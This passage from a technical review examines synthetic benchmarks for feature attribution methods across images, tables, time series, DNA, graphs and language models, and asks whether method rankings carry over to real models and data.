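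Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time is a simplification, because it assumes that the model processes each part separately, which the real network may not do. They argue that a heatmap also gives each feature its own number and cannot express combinations. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) lists the same simplification among the limitations of a similar test that deletes patches of photographs.

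Combinations of parts would be easy to test in FunnyBirds, because five parts have only 32 subsets and the training images include birds with any number of parts missing. A researcher could record the model's output for all 32 and calculate exact Shapley values as a second ground truth. Reporting scores against both ground truths would show how much a method's rank depends on the definition of importance. On PartImageNet, a set of photographs with marked parts, Lei You used the effect of removing a part as the ground truth. Exact Shapley values had a rank correlation of 0.433 with this effect, while occlusion, which is defined in nearly the same way, had 0.477.

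### Silhouettes

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended part removal to silhouettes, time series and tables. To make the silhouettes, they turned each bird white and everything else black. They dropped three classes because some had differed only in colour, leaving 47. They then added new final layers to a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs and trained those layers. The model reached an F1 score of 0.89.

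| Method | Similarity (SIM) | AUC | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

The AUC here is a version of AUROC that compares relevant pixels with randomly chosen ones. LIME has the best AUC but the worst similarity. A high AUC requires only that the bird's pixels outrank the background, while similarity depends on how the attribution is divided among the parts, which LIME did badly. LIME and KernelSHAP score superpixels, which follow the sharp outline of a silhouette, and they hide a superpixel by turning it black. Hiding a piece of black background changes nothing, so the background gets a score near zero whatever the network has learned. A copy of the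 silhouette, used as a trivial baseline, would probably also have a high AUC.

The methods also differ greatly in consistency, which the averages don't show. For DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the gradient, the standard deviation of similarity across images is about 0.43. The largest possible standard deviation for scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.38 is 0.49, so these three methods must have scored close to 0 or close to 1 on most images. LIME's standard deviation is only 0.16, because its scores were mediocre on most images.

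Some methods may have scored lower because they used few samples. RISE used 600 random masks, a tenth of the number in the original FunnyBirds tests. KernelSHAP used 25 samples, too few to determine a separate score for each superpixel if the image has more than 25 superpixels.

The removal is also less natural than in the original FunnyBirds. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove a wing by turning its pixels black, which also deletes any part of the body behind it. The original program would have drawn that part of the body. A silhouette with part of its body missing may be an off-distribution input, which is the problem that FunnyBirds avoids.

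### Why the gradient wins on tables

A number in a table has no natural "removed" state. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore restrict each of their three features to values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and define a feature's importance as the fall in the network's output when that feature drops by one step. The features have about 1.03 million possible combinations of values, and they trained the network on roughly 4 million rows, so the training data almost certainly include nearly every input that such a drop can produce.

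The choice of step explains most of the result. For a small step, the fall in output is approximately the step size times the slope:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × (gradient for xᵢ)

The similarity score first scales the importances to sum to 1, which removes the factor of 0.01 and leaves each feature's share of the gradient.

The labels come from Cortez and Embrechts's rule, a sum of three sine curves weighted 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The next table shows each feature's share under each definition, applied directly to this sum for simplicity, at the input (0.9, 0.3, 0.3).

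| Definition | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Similarity to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: a step of 0.01 | 0.197 | 0.536 | 0.268 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.190 | 0.540 | 0.270 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.744 | 0.171 | 0.085 | 0.45 |

The feature x₁ supplies about three quarters of the sum, but the sine curve is almost flat at 0.9, so a small change in x₁ barely changes the sum. Integrated gradients measures what x₁ has added since zero, while the ground truth measures only what its last hundredth added. If the designers had set each feature to zero instead of changing it slightly, integrated gradients would match the ground truth exactly in this example, and the gradient would score 0.45.

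The network outputs a probability, but this does not help integrated gradients much. If the network has learned the rule, the steepness of the probability curve multiplies all three slopes equally, so it does not affect their shares. In the test, the gradient scored 0.980, LORE came second with 0.784, and integrated gradients scored 0.642. LORE's result is expected, since it studies examples close to the input and the truth describes a very small neighbourhood.

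KernelSHAP scored 0.601. Like integrated gradients, it used zero as the value for a missing feature and measured something different from the ground truth. Using 25 samples probably did not lower its score, because three features have only eight subsets and 25 samples usually cover them all.

Scaling the three changes to sum to 1 also gives inputs far from the decision boundary as much weight as inputs near it. Far from the boundary, the network's predictions are nearly certain, and a step of 0.01 in any feature barely changes its output. Repeating the test with several step sizes and reporting inputs near the boundary separately would make the result more informative.

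### Time series

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turn a picture of a bird into a time series by following the outline of its silhouette and recording the distance from the centre at each point. Each series has up to 1,251 points. A tail becomes a stretch of the series, and they measure the tail's importance by removing it from the picture and tracing the outline again.

Their classifier applies many random filters to the series and feeds the outputs to a linear model. Its F1 score is only 0.63, so the attribution results are weak evidence about how the methods would perform on a more accurate classifier.

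Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed so that each position in the series refers to the same place on the bird before and after the removal. This keeps the distances comparable, but removing the tail changes the length of the outline, so the points after the tail can move to new positions. The fall in output may partly reflect this misalignment.

RISE had the highest similarity, 0.522, followed by LIME with 0.442. Two versions of T-SHAP, which scores stretches of time instead of single points, reached 0.424 and 0.386. KernelSHAP scored 0.007. If all 1,251 points were equally important, a method that put all its attribution on nine of them would score 9/1,251, which is also 0.007. KernelSHAP's AUC of exactly 0.500 is consistent with this, since almost all points would tie at zero. The failure may therefore come from a setting that limits the number of nonzero scores rather than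 from Shapley values themselves.

Earlier benchmarks for time series plant a known signal in the data instead of measuring the effect of removing parts of it. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 synthetic datasets by combining ten signal layouts with seven kinds of background. Each example is typically a grid of 50 features and 50 time steps. To plant the signal, they added 1 to every value inside a box of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other.

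They knew that a model might not need the whole box. With independent background noise of standard deviation 1, averaging only three cells from the box classifies 96% of examples correctly, and they reported results for models with accuracy above 95%. To find out what a model needed, they replaced the highest-scoring cells with fresh values from the background process, which keeps the inputs close to the training data, and recorded the loss of accuracy. They also measured precision and recall against the box.

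Most methods found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every feature at those steps, informative or not. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest loss of accuracy had the lowest precision and recall. A method that finds only the few cells the model depends on can cause a steep loss but still have poor recall, because it misses the rest of the box.

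Ismail and colleagues improved the maps with a two-step procedure. They masked each time step and measured how much the attributions changed, then did the same for individual features within the important steps, and multiplied the two results. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) reused the benchmark to test a training method meant to produce clearer attributions.

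The package *xaitimesynth*, which Baer released in March 2026, makes such datasets easier to build. The user chooses a background, such as noise or a random walk, and adds a class-specific shape in a time window, at a random position if desired. Baer warns that the process can introduce unintended differences between classes, which a model may use instead of the shape.

This could easily happen in the package's own example. One class contains a single upward pulse and the other a burst of oscillation, and the example then standardises the data. If the package rescales each series separately to a mean of zero, the pulse pushes the rest of its series below zero. The oscillation already averages about zero, so its background stays where it was. A model could then learn the class partly from the background level, outside the window that the mask marks as relevant.

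## Whether scores on synthetic tasks carry over to real models and data

People often use synthetic benchmarks to choose an attribution method for a real model. They reason that if method A beats method B on a synthetic task, A will also be more faithful on the real model. This conclusion depends on four conditions:

- The real data resemble the synthetic data in their features, in the correlations between features and in how features combine to determine the answer.
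- The real model resembles the model in the benchmark.
- The user runs both methods with the settings and baseline that the benchmark used.
- The user wants to know what the ground truth measures.

The correct attributions for real models are unknown, so researchers can rarely test directly whether scores on synthetic tasks carry over. But they can change the data, the model, the settings or the question and see whether the ranking of attribution methods changes.

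### More realistic DNA

Some stretches of DNA control which genes are active in a cell. Proteins attach to these stretches at short sequences of letters called motifs. Researchers train networks to predict from the letters whether a stretch is accessible to proteins in a given type of cell. Zheng and colleagues tested a method based on Grad-CAM on a simple simulation of this task, and it did well. In the simulation, a sequence of 1,000 letters was positive if it contained one particular motif, with a six-letter core, at a random position.

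In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) built a harder simulation from real DNA. They took 400-letter stretches accessible in one of five cell types and searched them for motifs. They then shuffled the letters to destroy everything else and put the motifs back in their original positions. They made the negative examples the same way, from stretches accessible only in other cell types. Both classes therefore contain motifs, so a network has to learn where they occur and which ones occur together.

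On these data, DeepLIFT tended to find the motifs best, and the Grad-CAM-based method did relatively poorly. Prakash and colleagues attribute the poor result to Grad-CAM's use of a single weight for each feature map, averaged over all positions. This averaging matters little if one filter can recognise the whole motif and the motif's position is irrelevant, as in the simple simulation, but in real DNA a motif's effect can depend on its position and on the motifs around it.

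Two comparisons support this explanation. The method did worse on a network whose first filters span 8 letters than on one whose first filters span 19 and can recognise more motifs on their own. On the network with the shorter filters, multiplying each activation by its own gradient, without averaging, worked much better than the method did at the same layer.

The two simulations also differed in other ways, such as how the networks were trained, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to realism alone. The harder dataset is still a simulation, and its mask marks every motif that the search found, even though some may have no effect without the right neighbours. In-silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time and records the effect on the output, may have lost points for correctly giving such motifs low scores. Prakash and colleagues suggest this as one reason it usually came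 second to DeepLIFT.

### The same shapes on different backgrounds

A much smaller change to the data can also alter a ranking. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, tested 13 methods on three sets of images that contain the same kinds of shapes on different backgrounds. Every image in the first set has the same striped background, every image in the second has the same wood texture, and the third set draws its backgrounds from a pool of 5,640 textures. They trained the same convolutional network separately on each set, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy every time.

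Each cell gives the earth mover's distance from the ground truth, where lower is better, and then the similarity (SIM), where higher is better.

| Method | Stripes | Wood | Varied textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.035 / 0.060 | 0.032 / 0.068 | 0.019 / 0.245 |
| LRP | 0.053 / 0.099 | 0.032 / 0.094 | 0.022 / 0.202 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 / 0.077 | 0.045 / 0.073 | 0.030 / 0.144 |
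| Gradient | 0.074 / 0.061 | 0.056 / 0.047 | 0.030 / 0.119 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.075 / 0.048 | 0.036 / 0.095 | 0.032 / 0.143 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 / 0.084 | 0.313 / 0.029 | 0.256 / 0.038 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.442 / 0.031 | 0.310 / 0.017 | 0.281 / 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.460 / 0.025 | 0.387 / 0.010 | 0.394 / 0.015 |
| RISE | 0.913 / 0.031 | 0.823 / 0.017 | 0.302 / 0.039 |

The ranking of methods carries over between datasets better when they are scored by earth mover's distance than by similarity. The rank correlation between any two of the datasets, calculated from the averages for all 13 methods, is between 0.86 and 0.91 for distance and between 0.52 and 0.78 for similarity. For example, Grad-CAM has the second-highest similarity on stripes but only the eighth-highest on varied textures. By distance, the first five methods in the table are the best five on every dataset, but their order changes, so distance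 is more reliable for separating good methods from bad ones than for identifying the best one.

RISE improved greatly when the backgrounds varied. RISE works by hiding parts of the image, and a network trained on only one background may give erratic outputs when part of it is hidden. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that the network trained on varied textures had learned to ignore the background. If so, changing the data also changed the model. RISE also did well on FunnyBirds, whose training images included birds with missing parts.

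### Real datasets and other networks

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison on real data in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They applied 17 attribution methods to photographs and other images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points. For each kind of input, they used three datasets and three network designs (two convolutional or similar networks and one transformer). They had no ground truth, so they scored the methods on 20 measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity. Most of the faithfulness measures depend on how the output responds when the input is changed, so off-distribution inputs can distort them.

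The rankings mostly carried over between datasets and between networks, as long as the kind of input stayed the same. But the ranks of Grad-CAM and its relatives varied more between networks. LRP's ranks also differed between convolutional networks and transformers, which need a different version of the method.

The methods' ranks often changed between kinds of input. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank of 17 methods on images and the best of 14 on point clouds. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, also called Gradient SHAP, because they say it was consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and stability. But in their table, its average faithfulness rank on point clouds was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle.

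The ranks also don't show how much the measures disagree. One attention-based method came first on three of the 11 faithfulness measures for images and 16th or 17th on three others. For occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods, only about 27% of cases showed significantly more agreement between the measures than random rankings would.

These results allow a rough check of the synthetic rankings. LIME and KernelSHAP did badly on the images with shapes and also had poor faithfulness ranks on real images. LRP had the best or second-best distance on all three backgrounds and led the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, but its average faithfulness rank on real images was 12.5 out of 17. LRP may still be faithful on real images, because the measures may be wrong and the networks included transformers. But these tests on real data give little support for choosing LRP on the basis of its synthetic scores.

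### Settings and baselines

A synthetic score reflects the settings used in the test, and the same method may perform differently with other settings. On the DNA data, DeepLIFT consistently worked better with shuffled copies of the same sequence as its baseline than with a baseline of all zeros or one based on the average frequency of each letter. Prakash and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of shuffled copies and levelled off at about 20. The choice of baseline mattered more than the choice between two versions of DeepLIFT.

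Integrated gradients had a different problem, which is that it uses inputs unlike any in the network's training data. Each DNA letter is encoded as four numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Halfway along the path from a baseline with a G to a sequence with an A, the position is half G and half A. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than input times gradient, which needs no such intermediate inputs. Doubling the number of steps along the path from 10 to 20 made almost no difference. Prakash and colleagues then recorded the network's output along the path and found that it could move away from its final value before reaching it.

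This check needs no ground truth, so anyone can repeat it on a real network. The advice to use about 20 shuffled copies may also help with real DNA, but other kinds of data need their own tests. Scoring settings matter too. Karagoz and colleagues found that keeping only the highest attributions changed the results more on chest scans than on simple synthetic images.

### Agreement between scores with and without ground truth

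If synthetic scores agreed with measures that need no answer key, researchers could use those measures on real data with more confidence. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, report such agreement for GNNs. Their attribution method, CF², looks for a small set of edges that is both sufficient and necessary for a prediction. Edges are sufficient if the GNN makes the same prediction from them alone, and necessary if removing them changes the prediction. With PS as the percentage of explanations that are sufficient and PN as the percentage that are necessary, the combined score is

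F_NS = 2 × PN × PS / (PN + PS)

They compared this score with F1 against the known motif on three datasets. Each cell gives F1 and then F_NS, both in percent.

| Method | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Filtered molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 66.6 / 72.1 | 75.7 / 90.1 | 72.6 / 98.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 60.1 / 55.9 | 68.1 / 74.8 | 68.9 / 82.7 |
| Gem | 64.2 / 56.5 | 57.2 / 46.0 | 54.7 / 79.6 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 56.8 / 53.2 | 59.1 / 48.4 | 47.4 / 13.9 |

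F1 and F_NS rank the four methods in the same order on each dataset, so the rank correlation is 1.00. If accuracy replaces F1, the correlation stays at 1.00 on Tree-Cycles but falls to about 0.8 on the other two datasets, because in each, two methods with adjacent ranks swap places.

Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match on one dataset about 4% of the time. Three matches are unlikely to be luck, but they come from very similar cases. On all three datasets, the GNN was about 98% accurate and one known motif explained the label. For the molecules, Tan and colleagues ensured that the motif explained the label by keeping only the 2,301 of 4,337 whose label matched the presence or absence of one chemical group. Their other two datasets have no known motifs, so nobody can check whether the agreement continues there, and the GNN's accuracy on them was only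 69% and 71%. One of the four methods was also designed to satisfy the two criteria that F_NS measures.

The agreement probably does not hold in general, because in several of the GraphXAI tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the method that overlapped most with the ground truth was not the most faithful.

### When the user asks a different question

A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve their chance of approval. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably answer such questions for neural networks in general, even when computed exactly.

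Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A complete method's attributions sum to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, a linear method gives each feature an attribution that depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The problem appears even in a model with one feature. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). The three models below consist of straight lines between the listed points.

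| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Flat near the input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling near the input | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The feature gets an attribution of 1 in all three models, but a small increase in it raises one model's output, lowers another's and leaves the third's unchanged. Conversely, two models that behave identically near the input get different attributions if their outputs at the baseline differ.

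The theorem extends this to any number of features under two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The set of possible models must include models that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second requirement.

Suppose a user now tries to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from a feature's attribution. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising falling models as falling, and specificity is the chance of recognising rising models as rising, each for the hardest model of its kind. For every possible decision rule,

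specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignored the attribution and answered at random could reach equality, so the attribution offers no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

Many synthetic tasks use models that are too simple for the theorem to apply. In a linear model, a positive attribution for a feature above its baseline always means that raising the feature raises the output. A method can therefore score perfectly on the applicant's question in a linear benchmark and fail on it with a neural network.

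The theorem concerns the hardest models in a set, and trained networks might be easier. To address this objection, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

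SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly did on images. The image test is severe because it treats single pixels as features, while people usually read a heatmap by regions. The tabular results are more relevant to how people use attributions, since an applicant, for example, can ask about one entry on a form.

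Despite the theorem, a user can still use a complete method to see how the difference between an output and its baseline divides among the features, and the gradient to answer questions about sufficiently small changes. A user can also change the feature and run the model again. If the output cannot change too abruptly, enough runs will detect any effect above a chosen size. For a group of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would find more than 90% of such effects with no false alarms, under particular limits on how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that the user varies together.

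### Cues that nobody suspects

In most benchmarks with planted cues, the scorer knows where the cue is, unlike a user looking for hidden faults in a real model. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would alert someone who had no particular cue in mind. Because such a person may look only at ordinary images, the researchers compared heatmaps from models that relied on the cue with heatmaps from normal models, on images with and without the cue. They concluded that the explanation methods were ineffective at revealing an unknown cue.

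This test differs from scoring overlap with a mask. An attribution can score well by putting twice the weight on a watermark that would be expected from its area, but a user who sees that heatmap still has to notice the watermark, suspect it and rule out a harmless explanation. The later watermark study by Clark and colleagues also found heatmaps to be weak evidence of what a model had learned, though it was not an exact repeat.

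### Language models

Tests with planted words have mostly used small or older models, such as LSTMs and BERT. These models gave one label for a whole text, whereas a current language model produces an answer of many tokens. An attribution for one of those tokens may explain little of the whole answer. Few such tests appear to have been run on the strongest current models. Researchers could run them on models with public weights by fine-tuning one copy on texts with a planted cue and another on the same texts with the cue made uninformative.

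Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions on features inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, instead of on its input words. They extracted 32,768 features from one layer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then used SHAP to find the features that mattered to each classifier.

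To get the ground truth, they steered the language model by increasing one feature at a time at the last token, and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations with the size of this effect and with its direction, across 116 features.

| Attribution | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
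| SHAP, neural classifier | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP's correlations with the size of the effect were statistically significant but weak, and its correlations with the direction were not significant. Attribution methods agreed with one another much better on the neural classifier, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods was weak evidence that they had found the features that affect the language model.

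The comparison is harder on SHAP than it looks. SHAP explained the classifiers, while steering measured the output of GPT-2, and a classifier can rely on features that have little effect on GPT-2's choice of words. The way that Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores also affects the result for direction. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP value equals

weight × (average activation in the test reviews − average activation in the background reviews)

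Both sets of reviews are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly random. The weights alone predicted direction fairly well. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP values for single sentences and switched features off instead of increasing them, the average correlation with direction among active features was positive, but only 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural one.

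They also made 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference, either by adding a clause that expressed a sentiment or by deleting the only sentiment word. When SHAP scores were used to pick out the features whose activation had changed, the AUROC was 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, where chance is 0.5. The weak result for deletions resembles the failures on images where the evidence was a missing object. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that it may also arise because a deletion changes many features slightly. All these results come from one layer of one small model, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

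Another approach is to train a model so that attributions are easier to compute correctly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to fill in masked tokens. Replacing a word with the mask therefore produces a kind of input the model saw in training. This may also explain a result from one planted-word test on BERT, which was trained on masked text too. Integrated gradients did much better there with the mask as its baseline than with the padding token. A familiar baseline removes one source of error, but the method still has to divide credit between words that have an effect only in combination or that make each other redundant.

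### Rejecting methods instead of certifying them

Defenders of synthetic tasks can reply that the tasks are meant to find methods that fail, not to prove that any method works. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explicitly aim to identify methods with low fidelity and eliminate them from further research.

However, one failure is not enough reason to drop a method altogether, because the method may still be useful on other data or models. RISE had the worst distance on the striped images but improved when the backgrounds varied. LIME was among the worst methods on all three backgrounds, but it found nearly all the single planted tokens in short reviews with BERT.

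The case for rejecting a method is stronger when researchers know why it failed and can look for the same cause in the real setting. The DNA study meets this standard better than most, because Grad-CAM's averaging ignores position, position matters in real DNA, and scores rose when Prakash and colleagues removed the averaging. *XAI-Units* traced DeepLIFT's errors in a hand-set network to a missing correction in the Captum library, which users can apply to any model.

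Someone with a particular application can also build a synthetic task around it. Prakash and colleagues kept the real sequence lengths, the motif positions and networks pretrained on real DNA, and changed only what they had to in order to know the correct attributions. A hospital could plant a mark in its own scans, train the network it intends to use, and compare the attributions with those from a control network for which the mark is uninformative. If a method's attributions do not distinguish the two networks, the method is a poor choice for finding such marks in that hospital's scans. Passing this test is relevant evidence, but it covers only a cue that someone thought to plant.
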